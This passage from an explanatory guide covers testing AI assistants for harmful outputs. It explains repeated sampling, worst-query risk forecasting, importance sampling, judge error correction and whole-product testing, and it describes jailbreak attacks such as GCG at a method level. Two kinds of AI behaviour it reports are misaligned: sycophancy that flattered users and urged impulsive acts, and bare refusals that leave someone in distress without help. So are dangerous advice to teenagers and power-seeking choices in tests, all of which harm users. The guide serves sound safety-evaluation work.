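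The four models in the main experiments were small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers accessed them directly, without a product's filters, which might have blocked many of the harmful responses. The larger Qwen3 32B was harder to break. Even 1,024 plain samples per prompt produced a harmful response to only 56% of AdvBench prompts. When the researchers added a known type of jailbreak text to each prompt, 64 plain samples produced a harmful response to 99% of them, compared with 64% for a single response generated by always choosing the most likely token. Testers who find a promising form of request should therefore sample it many times before giving up on it.

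### Forecasting the worst request

Sampling can measure the requests that testers have, but a product will receive many more after release. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast two kinds of risk for those future requests. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n requests. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful response when the product answers each of the n requests once:

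1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous. If each of 10,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of eliciting a harmful response, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one request elicits a harmful response, is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk from how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

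Here is an invented case, simplified to two measured points. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001 among 100 requests and 0.01 among 1,000.

| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability | Measured or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two-thirds. Multiplying p itself by ten each time would instead give 0.1 and then 1, which would mean that the worst of 100,000 requests always causes harm.

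The main experiments used two Claude models and their base versions. Another model wrote requests for dangerous technical information, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the more worrying error, since a company relying on them could release an unsafe product. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

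Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and counted those containing a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In three cases out of four, they were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

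The method also worked on requests with no hostile purpose. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the worst of these prompts were to lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its actions in real work.

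All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later requests come from the same distribution. A hospital would break this assumption if its staff wrote the test questions in English and many patients then wrote in Spanish. Attackers break it too, because they change their approach when something fails. A small trial with real patients would give a better sample, but only while patients keep using the assistant in the same way. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests, while a popular product may receive millions of times as many.

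*Estimating Tail Risks* later made similar forecasts from measured probabilities of harm. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups. Real users' requests would probably differ more from the test set than the two groups differed from each other.

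### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasts depend on good estimates of elicitation probabilities, but plain sampling is inefficient when harm is rare. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 can take around a million responses. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of the problem. They asked how often a small model would choose a particular next token when the input varied at random. They ran the model on more than four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

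One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that were likely to produce the token. The other, *activation extrapolation*, fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and calculated the chance of an extreme result without needing an example. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. But the setting was far from a real safety test, because the models had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of random tokens, and the output was one token at a temperature of zero.

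*Estimating Tail Risks* applies importance sampling to whole responses. The researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a "steering" vector to its internal values as it wrote. They calculated the vector from the average difference between those values on safe and unsafe examples. After sampling from the unsafe version, they gave each harmful response the weight

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

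and divided the sum of the weights by the number of samples. Suppose that 200 out of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0002. Plain sampling would need 5,000 responses to expect even one.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The approach also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on small sets of harmless but leading questions. But if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce, a run will usually miss that harm and the estimate will be too low.

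*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. Like Hajra and colleagues' method, it copies some partial responses and drops others, but it also tracks how much probability each one represents. Suppose a model starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and after a few words 990 look like refusals and 10 look like answers. The program copies and drops responses until it has 500 of each. The answers still represent 1% of the probability, so each now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 25 of the answers are harmful and none of the refusals are, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 25 × 0.00002, or 0.0005. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary samples would have a 61% chance of including no harmful responses.

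Liu and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average, no matter how the program groups the partial responses. A single run can still be far from the true value, especially when all the copies come from a few openings. The samples remain valid if the evaluators later change their definition of harm, which is useful while they are revising an output policy. By contrast, Hajra and colleagues' search program discards the weights, so an estimate of zero from it would mean little, and a high count would not give a probability.

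Zero estimates can also mislead in importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's setting and found that searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens because they had turned up no examples. The usual error score is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates, but their adjustment used the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

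Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own method usually performed best when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could perform best when underestimates counted much more. For a catastrophic harm, a company might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

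Most of these methods require access to the model's internals. A hospital that buys an assistant will rarely have that access, so it will have to rely on plain sampling and choose carefully what to sample.

### More requests or more samples?

With a budget of 10,000 responses, a tester could send 10,000 requests once each or 100 requests 100 times each. To estimate the average rate of harmful responses, it is better to send more requests. If N is the number of requests and K the number of responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

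(B + W/K) / N

where B is the variance between the requests' elicitation probabilities and W is the average variance among responses to the same request. For a fixed total T = N × K, this equals (K × B + W) / T, which is smallest when K is 1. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) both derive this rule.

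In an example from Miller, the requests' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between requests (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a request (W) is 1/6. Sending 1,000 requests once each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Sending 100 requests ten times each produces the same number of responses but doubles the standard error to 3.2 points.

Repeated samples lose value quickly. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the correlation between Claude Haiku 4.5's repeated answers to the same maths problem and got 0.44 on one test and 0.48 on another. At those levels, a tester learns no more about the average from any number of answers to one problem than from one answer to each of two or three problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking every question on a multiple-choice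 exam three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added new questions first. These figures come from tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation could be quite different for rare harms, but the formula relating it to the value of repeated samples is the same.

For the same total number of responses, testing more requests also gives a better chance of finding at least one failure. Suppose that 1 request in 100 fails half the time and the rest never fail. A tester who sends 100 random requests once each has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, while one who sends 10 random requests ten times each has a 10% chance.

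This changes when new requests are expensive. If a new request costs c, and each response costs s to generate and judge, the best number of responses per request is

K = √((c / s) × (W / B))

which is a standard result in survey design. If a pharmacist's time makes a request cost 100 times as much as a response, and W is nine times B, the best number is 30.

Repeated samples are also necessary when the question is about particular requests. Different questions call for different ways of dividing the budget:

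| What the tester wants to know | How to spend the responses |
|---|---|
| The average rate of harmful responses | One response to each of as many requests as possible |
| The worst-query risk | Several responses to each request, then more for those that fail most often |
| How many requests would fail after 1,000 attempts | More responses for the requests with the fewest failures so far |
| Whether one critical request is safe | Hundreds or thousands of responses to that request |

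The second row follows Jones and colleagues' suggestion that testers can stop sampling a request once it is unlikely to be among the worst. The third row is Kazdan and colleagues' rule. *Position* (2025) describes a more general two-step method, which takes a few samples of each request and then takes more where the results varied most. This method can miss rare harms. A request with an elicitation probability of 0.002 has a 98% chance of showing no failures in a first pass of ten samples, and the formula would then give it no more.

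If the hospital can collect 20,000 responses, it might send 10,000 different requests once each, drawn from a trial with patients where possible. It could then send 50 critical requests, including the one about the sleeping pills, 100 times each. For each of these requests, that would give an 87% chance of catching a failure that happens 2% of the time, but only an 18% chance of catching one that happens 0.2% of the time. The hospital could use the remaining responses to send the ten requests with the most worrying results another 500 times each. It should estimate their elicitation probabilities from these new responses alone, because it chose the ten partly for their earlier failures, some of which will have been due to chance.

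## Deciding which responses are harmful

One person spending a minute on each of the hospital's 20,000 responses would need more than eight working weeks, so evaluators leave most of the judging to software. If the software's definition of harm differs from the output policy's, the attack success rate won't measure how often attacks produce responses the policy defines as harmful.

### Kinds of judge

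The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the response as harmful if it finds none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not". With this list, a working recipe for something dangerous would count as a refusal if it included the words "never skip a step". Phrase matching is also close to useless for ordinary requests. Neither the safe answer about unwinding after work nor the harmful one contains a refusal, so the program would count both as harmful.

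A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. Classifiers differ in the inputs they use. OpenAI's Moderation service scores the response alone, Meta's Llama Guard 3 also takes the request as input, and the HarmBench classifier compares the response with a description of one harmful behaviour. Classifiers that detect toxic language are a poor substitute, because dangerous instructions can be politely worded. When Wan and colleagues tried one on 1,040 responses, it flagged three, none of which was among the 48 that a person had labelled harmful.

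Evaluators can also have a general-purpose language model judge responses using a rubric, which may be a one-line request for a harm score from 1 to 5 or a long list of rules. Some rubrics break the decision into parts. The StrongREJECT judge first checks whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. The JADES judge splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that answer each one, and combines the scores for those answers.

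Judges seem to agree with people more often when they break the decision into parts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the larger set, of 400 responses, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. A judge that gave a single overall verdict did noticeably worse. The team that built JADES also built this dataset, so the two may share assumptions, but JADES led on the other set as well. Both sets contain only English responses to jailbreaks, so the ranking may not hold for bad advice to ordinary users.

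| Kind of judge | Question it in effect answers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Is a stock refusal missing? | Flags jokes, nonsense and ordinary safe answers |
| Safety classifier | Does the text resemble its unsafe training examples? | Misses harms outside its categories, and may flag refusals that mention weapons |
| Model with a rubric | Does the response meet the written criteria? | Flags empty agreement, and refusals followed by harmless discussion |
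| People | Could this response do harm, as far as the reader can tell? | Readers disagree, and miss false claims they cannot check |

Model judges can make the errors in the third row even when their rubric includes a warning against them. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested responses that introduced a step-by-step guide and then stopped. One judge gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat such responses as harmless. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that accept audio, checked its judge on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to something harmless, such as prevention advice. Safe-completion training encourages responses of this kind, so a judge with this fault would penalise products for behaving as intended.

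### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Wan and colleagues distinguish *instruction compliance*, whether the model did what the request asked, from *harmful consequence*, whether the response could cause harm. In their experiment, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The response more or less followed the instruction, but nobody would believe the story. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the model judges treated it as parody.

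Their own labelling rule depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response counts as harmful if it agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, it must be able to cause harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) puts more weight on compliance and lets a response count as harmful even when its instructions would fail. Either rule is defensible, but the resulting rates measure different things. A developer may want to know whether refusal training held, while a hospital may want to know whether anybody could get hurt.

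Output-side testing needs a rule for judging responses by their consequences. If a parent asks for a dose of medicine, a judge that checks only whether the model complied would treat a correct dose and a dangerous one alike. If a judge takes a description of harmful behaviour as input, evaluators should give it the forbidden response from the output policy, along with the conversation as context.

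Asking about refusal and harm separately also helps. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a model judge decided first whether each response declined the request, and then whether it gave usable harmful content. Its verdicts on the second question matched human labels well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Recording both answers lets an evaluator find a bare refusal to the parent of a poisoned toddler, which the hospital also counts as harmful.

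### Eight judges, one set of responses

Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whoever built the judge model. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. Only 11 of the 76 measured the variety of the attacks.

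To see how much the judge matters, the team sent the 520 AdvBench requests to two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used an attack called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to each request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 harmful ones. The team then ran eight judges on the same responses:

| Judge | Rate, Llama 2 | Rate, Llama 3 | Harmful responses found, out of 48 | False alarms |
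|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | 48 | 0 |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 41 | 24 |
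| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 39 | 8 |

A judge can report nearly the right overall rate of harmful responses while missing most of them. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of 1,040 responses, or 5.6%, slightly above the true rate of 4.6%. But it missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses, and its 45 false alarms offset those misses in the overall rate. A developer who read all 58 flagged responses would find 13 real failures and never see the other 35. The GPT-4o judge with the 1-to-5 scale got the rate exactly right because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out.

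Accuracy is also a poor guide when harm is rare. OpenAI Moderation classified 92.3% of the responses correctly, but a judge that labeled every response safe would have been right on 95.4%. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses and labeled nearly all of them safe. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses.

The judges also disagreed about which model was weaker. The human labels show little difference between the two. By the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, Llama 2 failed more than twice as often as Llama 3, while by OpenAI Moderation's, Llama 3 failed more than twice as often as Llama 2. (Only the second gap was statistically significant once the team allowed for the number of comparisons.)

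Most of this conflict comes from how the classifiers handle misinformation and responses containing refusal phrases. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses. Of these, 32 contained a refusal phrase, and most responded to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses.

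The cutoff score for counting a response as harmful can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of judge. The GPT-4o judge with the 1-to-5 scale gives a rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 or more count, but 1.3% if only a 5 counts, as in some published work.

One person wrote and applied the labelling rule, so the 48 responses labelled harmful reflect that person's judgment. Another annotator might have labelled some of the fake news safe, which would have made OpenAI Moderation's record look better. But a refusal to help build a bomb is safe under almost any definition.

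### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for future patients. To know what it estimates, evaluators have to specify three things:

| What evaluators want to know about | What stands in for it in the test |
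|---|---|
| The success criterion, which is the correct ruling on any response, such as an expert's decision under the output policy | The judge |
| The distribution of goals, meaning which harmful aims matter and how common each one is | The list of requests |
| The conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and resources | The test setup |

Evaluators have to say how they combine multiple responses to the same request into one result, for example by counting the request as a failure if any of 50 responses is harmful.

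Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate is a sound measure of its own probability (*measurement validity*).

Sampling many responses and keeping the worst often breaks the first condition. One earlier study reported a success rate on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack, which varied the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG. But the study sampled 392 responses to each request for its own attack and kept the one that scored as most harmful, while it sampled only one response for GCG. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one that is.

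Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, 50 times each and with no jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, a single attempt had succeeded for 31%, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison between the two tests is only approximate, because the judges differed slightly and the new test used a temperature of 2, higher than most products use. Still, anyone who proposes an attack that gets many attempts should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

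The list of requests can break the second condition. The same 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, the researchers thought answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. A product that answers such questions will have a high success rate without doing much harm. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem, since requests in one category may be easier to get answered. If the requests in both categories come from real use, though, the rates do show which kind fails more often in practice.

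Judge errors can break the second condition as well. If α is the true rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge finds and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose that two products both give harmful responses half the time, and that the judge is right about 80% of each product's responses. For the first product, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses (t) and 16% of harmless ones (f), so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

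In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier found 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama 3's 26. Using the same judge for every product is therefore not enough to make the results comparable. Evaluators also need to measure the judge's errors on each product.

### Who can check the judge

Measuring those errors takes people who can recognise a harmful response. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator with programming experience could tell whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. In the hospital's test, a pharmacist would spot a dangerous dose that most other readers would miss in a fluent, confident answer. Responses should therefore go to different people depending on the kind of harm.

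Model judges have trouble with the same material. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also gave inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same response. This is a problem for output-side testing, which has to catch bad advice in ordinary language.

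Experts do not always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 responses about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different and fairly consistent clinical approaches. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held.

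Other results are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Four model judges agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, at 0.76 to 0.81. Unlike these clinicians, the psychiatrists rated single responses, and they used a different rubric, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

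The hospital should try its rubric on a small sample before relying on it. At least two suitable people should label each response independently. If they keep disagreeing about one kind of response, the evaluators can clarify the policy or report those responses separately.

### Measuring and correcting a judge's errors

Many evaluators check only the responses that the judge has flagged. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, reports that the company reviewed flagged content by hand and found overwhelmingly false positives or cases that were not egregious. A review like this catches false alarms, but it cannot find harmful responses that the judge passed as safe.

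*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation on a larger scale. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers accounted for false alarms. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. They would probably do better on a complete set, because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals. Taking a vote among judges did not reliably fix the errors, because the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong on some behaviours.

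A better check includes responses from both sides of the judge's decision:

1. Fix the judge's version, rubric and cutoff.
2. Run the judge on all the responses, then draw one random sample from those it flagged and another from those it passed.
3. Have people label both samples without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Scale the results up to the full set, and estimate the misses and false alarms.
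5. Repeat the check for each product, and for each language or kind of request where the judge may behave differently.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a more detailed version of the second step. Its judge scored responses on a ten-level scale, and the researchers sampled responses from every level, including the safest.

Suppose that the hospital's judge flags 300 of the 10,000 responses to different requests:

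| | Flagged | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 300 | 9,700 |
| Labelled by hand | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 120 | 4 |
| Estimated harmful among all | 180 | 48.5 |

An estimated total of about 229 responses are harmful, so the true rate is about 2.3%, compared with the judge's 3%. The judge correctly flags 180 of the 229, or 79%, and wrongly flags about 1.2% of safe responses.

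Skipping the scaling in the fourth step would greatly overstate the share of harmful responses that the judge finds. The judge found 120 of the 124 harmful responses in the labelled sample, or 97%, but the sample contains two-thirds of the flagged responses and only a twelfth of the others. The estimate of misses is also uncertain. With 4 harmful responses in a sample of 800 that the judge passed, the number among all 9,700 it passed could reasonably be from 13 to 124. Extra labelling would therefore be most useful among the responses the judge passed.

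Once evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can correct its results on later tests by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge reports 2% after the supplier updates the assistant, the corrected rate is (2% − 1.2%) / (79% − 1.2%), or about 1%. The estimated true rate has fallen by more than half, although the reported rate fell by only a third, from 3% to 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test results and the error rates.

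The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when t − f is small. For OpenAI Moderation in Wan and colleagues' data, t − f is only about 0.23, so a change of 1 percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for Llama Guard 3.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses. If evaluators used OpenAI Moderation's error rates across all 1,040 responses to correct each model's result separately, they would get −4.8% for Llama 2 and 14% for Llama 3. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction would make both results less accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a convenient sample of old responses can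 cause the same problem, because the judge may make more errors on the riskiest content.

No formula can recover the true failure rate from a result of zero if the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case with agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one deployment it reported no failures, a result compatible with almost any true rate.

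When a harm is rare, people may get a more precise estimate of its rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of the same number of human labels: measuring a judge's errors, or labelling a random sample of responses directly. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and safe responses, their formula implies that using it gives the more precise estimate only when its accuracy is at least about 96% for a true harm rate of 5%, or about 99% for a rate of 1%. A less accurate judge can still help by choosing which responses people read, as in the hospital example.

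Whatever method they choose, evaluators should publish the rubric, the judge's version, the cutoff, and both the reported and corrected rates. They should also report the number of misses and false alarms in the labelled sample, who labelled it, and what the labellers were qualified to check. Wan and colleagues suggest running a second judge when comparing products. If the two judges rank the products differently, people need to read the responses the judges disagree on before anyone chooses between the products.

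## Testing the whole product before and after release

A supplier's excellent safety results for the model inside its assistant would be a poor guide to what the hospital's patients receive, because patients never use the model alone. This would be true even if the supplier had used thousands of samples and a well-checked judge.

### Why a model's results do not carry over

Every part that the supplier or the hospital adds can make a response safer or more dangerous. The failures below are invented:

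| Part of the product | What it does | A failure that a test of the model alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the assistant's task and tone | An instruction to be reassuring leads it to play down an urgent symptom |
| Filter on requests | Stops some messages before the model gets them | The parent of a poisoned toddler types "overdose" and gets a stock refusal |
| Filter on responses | Blocks or cuts off some answers | The patient sees the dose but not the warning after it |
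| Memory | Adds facts from earlier conversations | The assistant applies one relative's allergies to another |
| Retrieved documents | Add text from leaflets and guidelines | The search finds an outdated leaflet |
| Tools | Let the assistant look things up or take action | It books a routine appointment for someone who needs an ambulance |
| Age settings | Change the rules for young users | A 14-year-old on a parent's account gets answers meant for adults |

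*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding document retrieval or slightly changing a system prompt made a model less safe. It also points out that HarmBench leaves filters out of its tests, although its designers recognise that filters matter. The likely reason is that there are too many possible set-ups to test.

Filters usually make a product safer, but they also change which failures remain. In the made-up traffic from the first section, 100,000 requests led to 100 harmful responses to openly harmful requests and 99 to ordinary ones. Suppose the supplier adds filters that catch 90% of the first group, because they can recognise the wording of those requests, but only 10% of the second. That leaves 10 harmful responses to openly harmful requests and 89 to ordinary ones, so ordinary requests now account for 90% of the total. The total has halved,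 but a tester who sent only openly harmful requests would report a tenfold improvement.

Test results can also depend on whether testers use the app or the API, the interface that programs use. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with accounts for three simulated teenagers. For each account, researchers entered 20 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse in a conversation of up to two hours. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, they then sent each prompt 20 times through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. An API request normally reaches the model without the app's system prompt, memory or account settings, so the 53% is better evidence about the model than about what a teenager would see in the app.

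The conversations in the app are fewer but more relevant. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them. ChatGPT typically warned the user but then gave a detailed, personalised plan, so a judge that only checked for warnings would have passed many of these answers. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the problem.

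Testers can check age settings only in the finished product. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media published results from its testing of ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised protections were not working as described. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group found failures in five key areas.

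### A framework from Singapore

Goh and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tried their framework on two chatbots for the public. The framework begins with a list of harms suited to the organisation. GovTech's list has three groups: undesirable content such as hate speech, unqualified specialist advice, and political content that could make the civil service look biased. The team split specialist advice by field so that developers could drop tests that don't apply. For example, developers of a chatbot that teaches biology can skip the medical tests because the chatbot is supposed to discuss medical subjects. The researchers advise splitting a category further only if the parts would need different fixes.

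The next stage tests the application as a *black box*. Its developers provide a single API for the whole application, including its filters and document search, and a program sends in prompts and scores the outputs. The same tests then work on applications built in different ways and on the next version of each one.

A black-box test doesn't reveal which part caused a failure. The hospital could find out by removing or replacing one part at a time and resending the same request many times. If a dangerous dose appears in 8% of responses when a certain leaflet is in the search results and in none when it is removed, the leaflet is the first thing to check.

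For the pilot, the team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to make another 33,600, an average of 21 disguised versions of each. The larger set therefore covers the same subjects in many more forms. The two chatbots responded quite differently, which the team attributes to the chatbots' set-up and context. The team found problems early enough for the developers to work on them before launch.

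Goh and colleagues wanted a rough check against simple attacks that an average user might try, and left multi-turn conversations and multilingual prompts for later work. Their framework tests the product rather than the model, but it is still input-side testing. The hospital could keep the black-box method and derive the prompts from its own list of forbidden responses.

The scoring needs more care. Goh and colleagues suggest that refusals can stand in for safety where an organisation wants its chatbot to stay off a subject. In their example, an organisation worried about liability doesn't want its refund chatbot to respond to messages about self-harm, even with a safe and sympathetic answer. Such a rule may protect the organisation, but it could leave a person in distress without help. Scoring refusals this way would also give the hospital's assistant full marks for refusing to help the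 parent of a poisoned toddler.

The safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe response. Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They also note that a poor score does not always rule out release, since measures such as requiring users to log in can reduce attacks. This second point applies mainly to misuse, because a login requirement does not protect a patient who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer.

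### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a company that tests the whole product can miss a harm that none of its tests measures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This can happen without a malicious request, such as when an upset user asks what to do.

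OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
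| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers were not specifically told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

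The update had good metrics, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

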